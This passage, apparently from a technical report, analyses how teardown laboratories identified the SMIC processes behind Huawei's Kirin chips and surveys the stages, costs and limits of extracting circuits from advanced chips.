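The widths of the wires provide a second clue. After one doubling, half of the gaps between the strips lie where a ridge stood, and the other half lie between neighbouring ridges. If the ridges were slightly too wide, the gaps where they stood are wider than the gaps between them, and the metal that later fills these gaps forms wires of alternating width. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if all the wires were printed in one exposure. STEEL found that the narrow M0 wires alternated between 21.5 and 24 nm in width.

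This alternation is good evidence of multiple patterning but does not show how many doublings took place. Quadruple patterning should leave four groups of widths, but Ahmad and Wagner acknowledge that they read the pattern only coarsely, as two groups, which double patterning also leaves. The main evidence for a second doubling on M0 is therefore its pitch.

The fins were harder to explain. In the processor cores they come in pairs, with the two fins in each pair about 32 nm apart and the distance from one pair to the next alternating between 78 and 88 nm. A single doubling could produce this spacing if SMIC had printed its ridges alternately 110 and 120 nm apart, but that would be unusual. STEEL resolved the question using the memory block that its misplaced cut had exposed. Logic and memory on one die should share an underlying grid of fins, and ridges 128 nm apart with two doublings would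 give both a 32 nm grid. The fit is loose, because on a strict 32 nm grid the distance between pairs would be 64 or 96 nm.

Ahmad and Wagner state that their cross-sections can separate double from quadruple patterning but cannot identify the wavelength of light used. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm and can print much finer lines directly. The comparison chip, the Helio G99, is made on TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV for several layers, but STEEL could not identify any of those layers.

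The widely repeated claim that SMIC made N+3 without EUV depends partly on knowledge of the equipment market. Export bans have kept the Dutch manufacturer ASML from ever selling EUV machines to China, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The signs of quadruple patterning are what one would expect from a factory without EUV, since a factory with EUV would have less reason to use that technique.

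### Why N+3 is not ahead of Intel 18A

STEEL's report drew attention for finding that SMIC's finest wires are closer together than Intel's. The M0 pitch is 32.5 nm in the Kirin 9030 and 36 nm in Panther Lake, Intel's first processor family on 18A. Ahmad and Wagner themselves call the comparison incomplete and cherry-picked. It sets SMIC's limit against a pitch that Intel chose for one product. The 18A process supports 32 nm, but Panther Lake has a wider pitch because Intel relied heavily on high-performance cells.

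Wire pitch affects density only through cell height, because the wires inside a cell have to fit between its two power rails. N+3's wires are 19 percent closer together than N6's, but SMIC used much of the gain to fit in a fifth M0 wire where N6 has four, so the cell is only 5 percent shorter. The extra wire makes it easier to connect the transistors inside the cell but does not add any transistors.

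Intel has less need for tightly spaced wires because 18A's power wiring is on the back of the die, which frees the front layers for signals. The formula gives about 164 million transistors per square millimetre for 18A's high-performance cells, which have a 50 nm gate pitch and a 180 nm height, and 113.4 million for N+3's only known library. N+3 is 38 percent less dense than 18A's high-density library. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* adds that 18A has gate-all-around transistors, while N+3 uses fins.

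Fine wires also have drawbacks. Each round of patterning adds steps that must line up with the earlier ones, and thinner wires have more electrical resistance. In the Kirin 9030, the M0 trenches taper towards the bottom more than the M1 or M2 trenches do, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to the tight pitch and the M0 trenches' greater depth relative to their width.

Software tests support the same conclusion, though they measure the whole chip. Apple's low-power core is 20 percent faster than Huawei's best core at integer arithmetic and draws 1 watt, while Huawei's draws 4.5. Apple's chips are made on newer TSMC processes and have better core designs, and the tests cannot separate the effects of these two advantages.

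### How far to trust the numbers

STEEL's figures come from a handful of cuts, and Ahmad and Wagner warn that the absolute values for the smallest features are approximate. They put more trust in differences between the two chips. N+3's fins, for example, are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times for N6's. A one-nanometre error would change both ratios but probably not reverse their order.

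The density comparison has less room for error. If N+3's gate pitch were 60 nm instead of 57 nm, its density would equal N6's, because 60 × 228 equals 57 × 240. Averaging over ten gates in one image makes a 3 nm error unlikely, unless the scale of the whole image is off. STEEL's measurements of the Helio G99 provide a check on the scale. They matched the gate pitch of 57 nm and cell height of 240 nm that others had already published for N7, from which N6 descends without a direct change in pitch. The fin pitch matched less well, at 34 nm against a commonly listed 33 nm.

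Known values can also mislead analysts who use them to explain away a measurement. STEEL measured an M2 pitch of about 43 nm on the Helio G99 but treats the true figure as about 40. This is reasonable, because the cut probably went through an area with few wires, where they lie further apart than the process requires. But on a process that nobody had measured before, an analyst would have no listed value to suggest the correction. This is true of the upper layers of N+3, and Ahmad and Wagner say denser areas of the chip may contain finer pitches in those layers than they found.

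Similar caution applies to features that did not appear in the cuts. STEEL found only one cell library in the Kirin 9030, and the cut meant to look for another in the graphics units landed on memory instead. A high-performance library could exist in a part of the die that nobody cut.

A single slice shows even less about what a circuit does. One of the security blocks that Petrie proposes for governed accelerators has 40,000 transistors. At N+3's density, it would occupy a square about 19 micrometres on each side, more than 30 times the width of a typical STEEL image. A cut through the middle of the block would show cells like those elsewhere on the die. It could establish which process was used to make the accelerator without revealing that the block was there.

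Errors can also arise when others interpret a laboratory's findings. In December 2025, the TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy called N+3 a "scaled extension" of N+2 and pointed to its tight metal pitch. His summary gave no dimensions, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* concluded from it that gate pitch and the basic shape of the transistors had not changed meaningfully, and that the gains came from wiring and layout. Six months later, STEEL's measurements showed that gate pitch had shrunk by 9.5 percent, the same percentage as cell height.

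Krishnamurthy also expected N+3 to have serious yield problems. The reasoning is sound, since every additional patterning step can introduce defects, but the forecast is based on the process's complexity and cannot be tested with a cross-section of a working chip.

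## How the Mate 60 Pro's chip was traced to SMIC's 7 nm process

TechInsights could identify the Kirin 9030's process fairly quickly because it already knew the process behind an earlier Huawei chip, the Kirin 9000S. In 2023 the firm did not yet know the Kirin 9000S's process, and the closest SMIC chip in its files came from a bitcoin miner.

### The bitcoin miner of 2022

In July 2022, TechInsights found what appeared to be a 7 nm SMIC process in a chip built only to mine bitcoin. In *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, the firm called the chip the most advanced SMIC product it had seen, but said only that it "may be leading to a true 7nm process".

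Analysts disagreed over whether to call SMIC's process 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that the mining chip's gate pitch and M2 pitch equalled those of TSMC's 10 nm process and that its fin pitch was larger. But TechInsights had said its first images suggested a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm process, according to PhoneArena's *China's largest foundry raises alarm with production of basic 7nm SoCs*. Both could be right if SMIC had copied TSMC's structures but spaced them further apart.

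The miner also did not show whether SMIC could make a phone processor. A phone processor needs large blocks of SRAM, the dense, fast memory used in caches, and a miner does not. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the think tank CSIS, gives this as the reason miners are easier to manufacture. TechInsights still added the miner to its library, and its *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* lists four reports on it: a floorplan, a process analysis, a process flow and a comparison with other companies' 7 nm processes. SMIC called this first process N+1.

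### From launch to publication in six days

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro around noon on August 29, 2023, for 6,999 yuan ($962). It had done no advertising apart from an open letter, according to Caixin's *Huawei Quietly Debuts Flagship Smartphone in Effort to Ride Sales Wave* (2023). Some sources date the launch to September 3 because full sales began that day, after a pre-sale that opened on August 29 (TechNode, 2023).

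The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China at the time. Her department ran the export controls that had largely shut Huawei out of 5G phones. Huawei's specifications for the new phone listed satellite calls but not the processor, and buyers soon posted speed tests that suggested 5G. Either the phone contained an old TSMC-made processor that Huawei had stockpiled before the controls took full effect, or SMIC had learned to make a new one.

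TechInsights did the teardown for Bloomberg News, according to OODA Loop's *Huawei Teardown Shows Chip Breakthrough in Blow to US Sanctions* (2023). Its analyst Dick James writes that the firm obtained the phone itself (*China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*), and its vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, writes that the phone reached the Ottawa laboratory less than a week after going on sale (*Huawei Strikes Back*). When the phone arrived, TechInsights announced that it wanted to find out whether the processor used SMIC's successor to the process used for the miner.

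The analysts had removed the chip from the phone by Sunday, September 3, the date on a Bloomberg photograph in the South China Morning Post. On Monday, Bloomberg published the result and TechInsights shared its report with Reuters, according to The Express Tribune's *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). TechInsights said in its announcement that it had analysed the phone "in the last 24 hours". A day was enough because the team needed to identify the chip's class of process and which company had made it, and already had reference data for the likely answers.

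The US government did not immediately endorse the finding. On Tuesday, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, declined to comment until he knew more about the chip's "character and composition", according to a Bloomberg story carried by AJOT, a transport trade publication. The Commerce Department referred to a "purported 7nm chip" in a statement quoted in WTTL's *All Eyes on Phones*. Officials may have known more than they said publicly.

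### What the team measured and what it judged

TechInsights measured the Kirin 9000S die at 107 square millimetres, 2 percent more than the 105 of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020. The size difference was a weak clue. The firm's later *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* lists the 9000S as 10.50 by 10.23 mm between the die seals (protective rings near the edge) and 10.66 by 10.39 mm for the full die. Those areas, 107.4 and 110.8 square millimetres, differ by 3 percent, so a 2 percent difference between two chips is meaningful only if the analysts measured both in the same way.

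The markings and layout were better evidence that this was a new chip. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process* notes that the part number had changed and that the floorplan now included processor and graphics cores designed by Huawei. These changes ruled out leftover stock of the Kirin 9000. They did not identify the factory, since Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, chooses the floorplan and could have sent it to any manufacturer willing to take the order.

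TechInsights attributed the chip to SMIC based on "various identifying features on the die", which Hutcheson likens to fingerprints. This was a judgement that outsiders can't check against the images, because the firm has not said publicly what the features were. Yole, which examined the same chip independently, described SMIC's role as an assumption. But there were few other candidates, because TSMC could no longer supply Huawei and SMIC was China's most advanced maker of logic chips.

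TechInsights' first measurements showed features finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than any it had seen at 5 nm, which was also evidence against the chip being a 5 nm part made by TSMC. The team then measured the gate, fin and lower metal pitches and concluded that the chip belonged to the 7 nm class.

The pitches were measured, but "7 nm" was a debatable classification. The announcement gave no pitches, but Ahmad and Wagner's 2026 comparison implies a gate pitch of 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm for this process, both larger than the 57 nm and 240 nm of TSMC's 7 nm process. However, TechInsights found single diffusion breaks in the Kirin 9000S, whereas TSMC's process uses wider double breaks. With the cell widths used earlier, Bohr's formula gives 1.474 ÷ (63 × 252), or about 93 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 90.6 million for TSMC's process.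 The label is therefore fair if it refers to density.

TechInsights also inferred the name "N+2". Hutcheson explains that it chose the name because the chip's standard cells were shorter than those of the miner's N+1 process. Huawei and SMIC did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about the findings.

### What the longer reports added

Over the following months, TechInsights sold a series of reports on the chip. For the process flow report, it compiled a spreadsheet of the hundreds of steps it believed SMIC had carried out. The spreadsheet gives equipment makers and cost analysts far more detail than a node name does.

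For the transistor report, the analysts measured how well individual transistors in one of the processor cores switch and how much current they carry. The report also describes 13 metal layers, 12 of copper and one of aluminium, and a "6T" cell library, whose cells are six wiring tracks tall. The dimensions implied by the 2026 comparison agree with the six-track height, because six M2 pitches of 42 nm make 252 nm.

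Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, published in early 2024, provided a partial check. It also reports 13 metal layers, and it identifies SK Hynix and Samsung as the makers of the memory stacked on top of the chip. According to CSIS, SK Hynix said it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the US sanctions and was investigating how Huawei had got the memory. A teardown can identify who made a memory chip but not who sold it to Huawei.

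System teardowns examined how much of the phone was Chinese. Hutcheson told Reuters that more than half of the silicon, and maybe two-thirds, was domestic, up from a third two or three years earlier (Goh, in *Huawei’s new smartphone uses more China-made parts than previous models*). Yole put the figure at 50 percent of "design wins", the parts Huawei had chosen. A Chinese outlet cited by Liang, in *TechInsights confirms Huawei's SoC made by SMIC N+2 7nm node*, put it at 90 percent of components. These figures measure different things. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 BRA-AL00 Smartphone* also lists "quite a few" unknown manufacturers, and the firm believes most, if not all, are Chinese.

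### Yield, volume and cost

By mid-September, public debate had shifted from whether SMIC could make a 7 nm phone chip to how many it could make. That depended largely on yield, which some commentators put at 10 percent. Industry sources told CSIS it was roughly 50 percent, compared with 76 percent for TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017.

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) argued in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that yield was good. Their sources in China had mentioned a defect density of about 0.14, presumably in defects per square centimetre, the usual unit. If fatal defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the defect density. For a die of 1.074 square centimetres, that gives e^(−0.15), or 86 percent.

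The table shows the chip cost and production volume that each yield would have implied. The costs use CSIS's figures of 550 dies and $10,000 per wafer, where the price is an assumption based on what Apple paid TSMC. The volumes use one industry source's estimate to CSIS that SMIC devoted about a third of its 35,000 advanced wafers a month to 7 nm production, or roughly 140,000 wafers a year.

| Yield | Fatal defects per cm² | Working chips per wafer | Wafer cost per working chip | Working chips per year |
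|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 55 | $182 | 7.7 million |
| 50% | 0.65 | 275 | $36 | 38.5 million |
| 86% | 0.14 | 473 | $21 | 66 million |

According to CSIS, Huawei's sales projections implied about 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023 and up to 60 million in 2024. At a 10 percent yield, SMIC could not have made enough chips for even the 2023 phones without more capacity. At a 50 percent yield, it could have made enough for 2023 but not for 2024.

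Patel and colleagues also argued that the transistors and lower wires in TechInsights' teardown images were fairly clean, and that a low-yield process probably wouldn't look so uniform. This is weak evidence about fatal defects. Even at a 10 percent yield, the average die would contain only about two of them, and a cross-section less than a micrometre wide would almost certainly miss both. The die in the phone had also passed its tests. The images are more relevant to failures in which a chip works but is too slow or uses too much power, which uneven transistors can cause. Patel and colleagues cited Chinese forum posts showing little such variation between phones, but conceded that none of their evidence was "bullet proof".

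Cost estimates have the same weakness. TechInsights estimated from its teardown of the standard Mate 60 that the processor cost $66.83. That precision is misleading because the wafer cost per working chip in the table changes ninefold across the yields analysts were then proposing.

US officials focused on how many chips SMIC could make. On September 19, Raimondo told a House committee that she had been "upset" by the phone's launch but that the government had no evidence SMIC could make 7 nm chips "at scale", according to KTVZ's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*. Two weeks later, she told the Senate that the phone was "incredibly disturbing" and asked for "different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim (2023), in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*). McCaul and Gallagher (2023), who chaired two House committees, asked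 for a classified briefing on the intelligence that had changed her mind. She may not have changed it, since a government can be alarmed by a capability before it has evidence of mass production. But she had not said how many chips would count as "at scale", so it was unclear what evidence would disprove her claim.

### The origin of the machines

The teardown could not show whose equipment SMIC had used. TechInsights had overreached on this point in 2022, when it claimed in the title of its comparison that SMIC had reached 7 nm "without access to western equipment & technologies". Industry experts told CSIS that China's equipment makers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced machine a 7 nm factory needs. CSIS concluded that SMIC was clearly using US technology.

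The evidence that named particular suppliers came from unnamed sources cited in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024). These sources said SMIC had used machines from the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research, as well as from ASML. Some of them said SMIC had acquired the American machines before October 2022, when the US banned such sales.

TechInsights said that SMIC had managed without EUV. This surprised many people, who thought a 7 nm process required EUV. James points out that TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm products with DUV alone, although production takes longer and yields are probably lower. Most of the machines were also legal to buy at first. CSIS explains that the 2020 US rule presumed denial of licences only for items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nm and below. Nearly all the equipment for those chips also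 works for 14 nm, so few machines met that description. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion.

Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC had bought other machines for 28 nm production and diverted them to 7 nm. CSIS heard conflicting accounts from industry sources and found no proof either way. Settling the matter would require purchase records and factory inspections, because examining the finished chip can't show what SMIC told its suppliers.

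The identity of the chip's maker mattered legally. Since August 2020, US rules had restricted the sale to Huawei of any chip made with US technology, wherever the factory was. If SMIC had made this chip for Huawei with American machines and without a licence, it might have broken the law even if it had bought every machine legally. At a House hearing on March 21, 2024, Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was asked whether SMIC had violated the rules. He answered "potentially, yes", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Six months after the teardown, he was still publicly treating its main conclusion as an assumption. "We'll assume that it was SMIC", he said, noting that this was what had been reported, according to AJOT's copy of Bloomberg's story.

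### Later chips, including one from TSMC

In late 2023, Huawei released the Qingyun L540, a laptop whose Kirin 9006C processor was rumoured to be a 5 nm chip made in China. That would have been a much larger advance than the Mate 60 Pro's 7 nm chip. TechInsights took the laptop apart, again for Bloomberg News, and in January 2024 attributed the chip to TSMC (Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024)).

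Huawei had evidently used old stock for the laptop's chip, an explanation that TechInsights had ruled out for the phone. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* gives two main pieces of evidence. The die had the same process and stack of metal layers as the TSMC-made Kirin 9000, and it was packaged in week 35 of 2020 (late August), shortly before Huawei lost access to TSMC.

The laptop case makes the earlier finding more credible. TechInsights had said to look for SMIC's new process before it opened the Mate 60 Pro, so a sceptic could worry that the team found what it expected. Many observers expected the laptop's chip to come from SMIC too, but TechInsights found that it did not.

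Two later phones helped answer the doubt about volume. Experts had suggested that the Mate 60 Pro might be a one-off, but in April 2024 TechInsights concluded with "high confidence" that SMIC had also used N+2 for the Kirin 9010 in Huawei's Pura 70 (Fortune, 2024). The Mate 70 series was then rumoured to have a 5 nm chip, but TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* identified a Kirin 9020, again made on N+2. A third generation of flagship phones on the same process makes it unlikely that SMIC produced only a handful of showpiece chips, though it still doesn't reveal the yield.

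The Kirin 9020's die measured 136.6 square millimetres, 28 percent more than the Kirin 9000S's 107, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall*. Huawei had no denser process available, so it had to enlarge the die to add circuits. Larger dies mean fewer working chips per wafer, which is a bigger problem for Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators because their dies are larger still. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that SMIC still had poor yields and that Huawei was unlikely to move past 7 nm until at least 2026. The first Kirin made on a denser SMIC process was the 9030, in late 2025.

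## From stripped layers to a circuit diagram

The findings about Huawei's chips did not require circuit extraction. Karadağ and colleagues divide that process into five stages. Analysts prepare the sample, photograph each layer, join the photographs, identify the wires and transistors in them, and assemble these into a netlist. Mistakes carry forward, so a speck of dust during sample preparation can end up as a missing connection in the netlist.

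### Removing the layers

Analysts first examine a cross-section of one die to learn what to expect, then strip other dies layer by layer. They can dissolve a layer chemically, polish it away or bombard it with ions, and they often combine these methods.

The surface has to stay flat as layers are removed. The lowest metal layers are only tens of nanometres thick, while a phone processor is about 10 millimetres wide. If the surface tilts by 50 nanometres from one edge to the other, the analyst may expose one layer on the left and a different one on the right. That slope is equivalent to 5 millimetres over a kilometre.

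Analysts also have to know when to stop. They can check the surface in an SEM at intervals, or monitor the ultraviolet light the material gives off under the ions. If they stop too early, leftover material hides the layer and can build up electric charge under the microscope's beam, which spoils the image. If they go too far, they destroy wires they have not yet photographed and need another chip. Torrance and James estimate one sample per metal layer and one more for the gates, so a chip with 15 metal layers would use up 16 samples, which would cost $480,000 at the H100's 2023 price.

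### Photographing a whole die

An SEM scans an electron beam across the surface and records a brightness value for each point. Analysts choose the detector to suit the layer. For wiring, they collect electrons that bounce back from the sample, because these make metal stand out from insulation. For transistor gates, they collect electrons that the beam knocks loose near the surface, because these show fine relief.

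The number of pixels needed to image a chip depends on the pixel size. The narrowest wires STEEL measured in the Kirin 9030 are 21.5 nm wide, or about four pixels across at 5 nm per pixel. At that resolution each pixel covers 25 square nanometres, so one layer of a 107 mm² die like the Kirin 9000S takes about 4.3 trillion pixels. One layer of an 814 mm² accelerator, the size of the H100, takes about 33 trillion pixels, or 33 terabytes at one byte per pixel.

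At 10 million pixels a second, the phone chip would need about 5 days of beam time per layer and the accelerator about 38 days. A conventional microscope can go faster. *Multiple-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy* uses a rate of 20 million pixels a second to estimate that a 2 mm block of tissue would take about 12 years to image. A multi-beam microscope scans many points at once, and Carl Zeiss Microscopy (2015) gave a top speed of 1.22 billion pixels a second for a 61-beam model, or the same 20 million per beam.

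The company's current model has 91 beams. ZEISS says it images a square centimetre in about three hours with 3.5 nm pixels, which works out at 756 million pixels a second. *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) reports that an experimental version recorded 1.7 billion pixels of a stripped graphics processor in 0.6 seconds. The table applies these speeds to one layer at 5 nm per pixel.

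| Microscope | Pixels per second | Phone chip, 107 mm² | Accelerator, 814 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beam | 10 million | 5 days | 38 days |
| One beam, faster | 20 million | 2.5 days | 19 days |
| 91 beams | 756 million | 1.6 hours | 12 hours |
| 331 beams | 2.8 billion | 25 minutes | 3.2 hours |

The last row is optimistic because it comes from a single exposure. An accelerator layer would need about 19,000, and the microscope has to move the sample between them. The 91-beam figure of three hours probably includes some of this overhead, since 91 beams at 20 million pixels a second each would cover the square centimetre in 75 minutes.

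The single-beam rows can also understate the scan time, because fast scans produce noisy images. At 1.5 microseconds per pixel, scanning one layer takes 74 days for the phone chip and about a year and a half for the accelerator.

Some layers can be imaged with larger pixels. For the Kirin 9030's two thick top layers, 100 nm pixels would be small enough and would cut the pixel count by a factor of 400. The lower layers take most of the time. If ten levels of wires and vias needed 5 nm pixels, imaging an accelerator would take about 190 days with one fast beam, or 5 days with 91 beams. Beam time is therefore no longer the main obstacle for anyone with access to a multi-beam microscope. ZEISS lists reverse engineering of computer chips, including searches for built-in backdoors, among the machine's uses.

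### Joining the photographs

At 5 nm per pixel, a single-beam image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels covers a square about 20 micrometres wide. Even without overlaps, one layer of the phone chip would take about 255,000 such images, and one layer of the accelerator 1.9 million. Hepp and colleagues put the usual number at up to 1,000 images, which would cover less than half a square millimetre at this pixel size, so researchers evidently tend to image smaller areas or use coarser pixels.

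Analysts photograph the die in overlapping tiles, and software slides each tile over its neighbour until the shared strip matches. Small errors add up over a long row of tiles, so two routes across the die can give different positions for the same tile. Better programs therefore adjust many tiles together, which spreads out the remaining error instead of letting it collect in one place. In memory blocks, the repeating pattern can also produce a convincing match that is one row off.

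The mosaics then have to line up vertically. Analysts mark points that should coincide in two neighbouring layers, and software stretches one image to fit the other. With a wire pitch of 32.5 nm, a shift of only about 16 nm, or three pixels, puts a via halfway between two wires, and the software may attach it to the wrong one.

### Recognising wires and transistors

Analysts once did this stage by hand, crawling over large printed photographs, but software now does most of it. For metal layers, the simplest programs sort pixels by brightness. More advanced ones also use the rules chip designers follow, such as the spacing between wires, to reject impossible shapes.

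Designers build most digital logic from standard cells, so an analyst needs to work out each type of cell only once, however many copies the die contains. Software can identify the copies by comparing each patch of the transistor layer's image with a library of cell pictures. If no library exists for the process, analysts must first compile one by finding recurring patterns.

The damaging errors are those that break a wire or join two separate wires. Researchers often grade their software by the share of pixels it labels correctly, which is a poor guide to these errors. If software labelled 99.9 percent of an accelerator layer's pixels correctly, 33 billion would still be wrong. Most of those might be harmless errors along the edges of wires. But a via 20 nm across covers only about 16 pixels, so missing one hardly changes the score, even though it may change what the circuit does. Karadağ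 and colleagues recommend a measure that counts only electrically significant differences, but few researchers have adopted it.

### Building the netlist

Next, software traces every wire along its layer and through the vias to the layers above and below to find which cells are connected. If the previous stage matched whole cells to a library, the function of each cell is already known. If it found only individual transistors, the software has to work out which logic gate each group forms.

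A two-input NAND gate, for example, has two p-type transistors in parallel between the power supply and the output, and two n-type transistors in series between the output and ground. Each input controls one transistor of each type. A p-type transistor conducts when its input is low, and an n-type when its input is high, so the output connects to ground only when both inputs are high. Software that finds four transistors wired this way can replace them with a single gate labelled NAND.

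The effect of a given error rate depends on how much of the chip the analyst needs to reconstruct. Suppose the finished netlist has one wrong connection for every million transistors. A netlist of the whole H100, with 80 billion transistors, would contain 80,000 errors. Finding and fixing them at one a minute would take about eight months of full-time work. One of Petrie's proposed security blocks has 40,000 transistors, so if the errors fell at random, 96 percent of blocks that size would have none. At one error per 10,000 transistors, they would have four on average.

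### Working out what the circuit does

Hepp and colleagues treat netlist analysis as exploratory work that depends on what the analyst wants to know. Karadağ and colleagues describe four steps that usually build on one another.

The first step is to divide the gates into groups. Gates in the same module tend to have many connections to each other and to lie close together on the die. At a smaller scale, storage cells that share a control signal probably hold the bits of one number.

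Analysts then try to identify each group by comparing it with known circuits. If a group looks like an adder, they can check with a solver, a program that searches for an input on which the group and a reference adder give different outputs. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two circuits compute the same function, even if their gates differ.

The third step is to recover the algorithm, meaning the order in which these modules act and the conditions that control them. The control logic stores the current state and uses it to compute the next one, so its storage cells feed back into themselves. Analysts look for these loops to identify the control logic, but in real designs the loops often run through the data-handling circuits too, which makes the two kinds of logic hard to separate.

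The last step is to work out what the algorithm is for. In a governed accelerator, the earlier steps might reveal a counter that falls by one with each operation and disables an adder when it reaches zero. The analyst would still have to recognise this as a usage licence. Karadağ and colleagues found that published work on this step consisted only of manual analysis by experts.

Most methods for the earlier steps also assume an error-free netlist, which imaging does not supply. In one of the most complete reconstructions in the survey, Klix and others (2024) avoided this problem by studying an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user sets with a configuration file. They recovered the netlist from that file, without imaging the chip, and then produced a Python program that reproduced the circuit's behaviour.

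### Where machine learning helps

Machine learning has had its largest effect on the fourth stage, the recognition of wires and transistors. A neural network can learn to label images from examples labelled by hand, but preparing those examples takes a long time. Researchers have therefore generated artificial microscope images from chip layouts, which already provide the correct labels. A harder problem is that a network trained on one chip often does badly on another, because shapes and materials differ between processes, and brightness and noise vary with sample preparation and microscope settings.

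Researchers have recently tried to reduce this dependence on labelled examples. In 2024, some adapted Meta's Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects in pictures, to chip images. In 2025, Rothaug and others published a method that learns from unlabelled microscope images. Karadağ and colleagues still expect that people will need to correct the output.

In netlist analysis, machine learning mainly speeds up grouping and identifying gates. A circuit can be represented as a graph, with gates as points and wires as the lines between them. A graph neural network uses each gate's neighbourhood to predict what kind of module the gate belongs to. Work from 2025 also used models similar to the language model BERT to group single bits into multi-bit words.

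Chip designers have begun to plan defences against such tools. *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging* (2026) proposes circuits whose structure imitates that of other circuits, so that the network mislabels them. The disguise targets tools that judge structure, so an analyst could still test a suspicious label by simulating the circuit.

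The survey's literature search ended in December 2025, so its conclusion about manual analysis does not cover what AI agents may have done since. Agents that write and run software should be most useful once a netlist exists, because all the remaining work happens on a computer. Karadağ and colleagues describe existing tools as hard to combine, with incompatible inputs and settings that need manual tuning. An agent could convert the data, try different settings and check guesses with a solver. It could not restore a layer lost to polishing, though software can sometimes infer a missing connection from the rest of the circuit.

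### What the published record covers

Of the 187 papers in the survey, 87 concern recovering netlists from chips, 23 concern FPGAs and 77 concern netlist analysis. Only four papers are known to reach 22 nm or below, and research is falling further behind modern nodes. Factories have changed transistor type twice, while most researchers have stayed with the flat transistors used at 28 nm and older nodes.

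The survey team also tried to reproduce published results. They found 30 sets of code, images or other material, and gave up on a set only after trying for at least six hours. They reproduced the key results of seven papers, or 4 percent of the 187.

That percentage is better evidence that researchers do not share their work than that their methods fail, because most of the papers came with no public material to test. Only 18 had available material, working tools and results that the team could check, and the success rate among those was 39 percent. Every available tool ran, and the failures came mainly from missing data or missing programs for scoring the output.

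The groups likely to have the best equipment are also the most secretive. Authors with industry affiliations published supporting material for 7 percent of their papers, those with defence funding or affiliations for 10 percent, and everyone else for 19 percent. The survey also left out technical reports and work that was not peer-reviewed, where commercial laboratories are more likely to describe what they do.

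### Whether commercial laboratories are ahead

The first stage, stripping the layers, can clearly be done on advanced chips. *A New Delayering Application Workflow in Advanced 5nm Technology Device* (Kim, Tsao and colleagues, 2021) describes how to strip layers from a 5 nm chip with an ion beam. *Material analysis of Cu endpoint detection for advanced node PFIB delayering*, by Haimson, Dessolier and colleagues at Amazon's chip-design unit and the microscope maker Thermo Fisher, calls this kind of method standard in the industry and discusses its use as chips move beyond 3 nm.

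Both papers are about failure analysis, in which engineers look for the cause of a fault. Those engineers can usually consult the chip's design and choose a small area to expose. An outsider who wants a netlist lacks the design and needs every layer of the area. Still, a teardown firm could use the same ion beams to expose one small block of a leading-edge chip.

The best public evidence for whole dies comes from RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), a programme funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA that aimed to analyse 10 nm chips in full. The team combined a new ion-beam machine with a ZEISS multi-beam microscope and its own software for joining images. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes work that drew heavily on the programme.

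They removed the silicon from the back of the chip and worked upwards through the wiring. This exposes the transistors early, before repeated layer removal has made the surface uneven. It also lets analysts tell the two types of transistor apart by how the surrounding silicon looks under the electron beam. The lowest layers are thin and uniform, so they are quicker to remove evenly. Intel's 18A chips have power wiring on the back, which would be in the way.

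One published image of the lowest metal layer covers 64 by 50 micrometres. The 10 nm chip was near the limit of the microscope's resolution, but individual vias were visible, and the next layer up was clear enough to align with it. In other areas, capacitors, which store charge, wore away more slowly than the surrounding logic and kept traces of the layer above. On the second metal layer, the brightness of the wires varied so much that DiBattista and colleagues thought conventional software might be unable to trace them, though they had more hope for AI-based methods. Their results show that a laboratory can strip and photograph a whole 10 nm die, but they don't include a netlist.

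TechInsights offers circuit extraction for most types of chip, including processors and advanced packages with several dies, but does not name the smallest node at which it has done this. Its reports on the Kirin 9000S and 9030 described above cover packaging, manufacturing and transistors, which require only technology analysis or a system teardown. They don't show that the firm extracted the circuits of either chip.

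The leading firms can probably extract a chosen block from a chip at or near the leading edge. The delayering tools exist, imaging a small area takes little microscope time, and patent cases give clients a reason to pay. No public evidence shows that any firm has extracted a complete leading-edge processor, and few customers would need that done. For a governed accelerator, the ability to extract a single block matters more, provided that the analyst can work out which block to study.

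### X-rays instead of delayering

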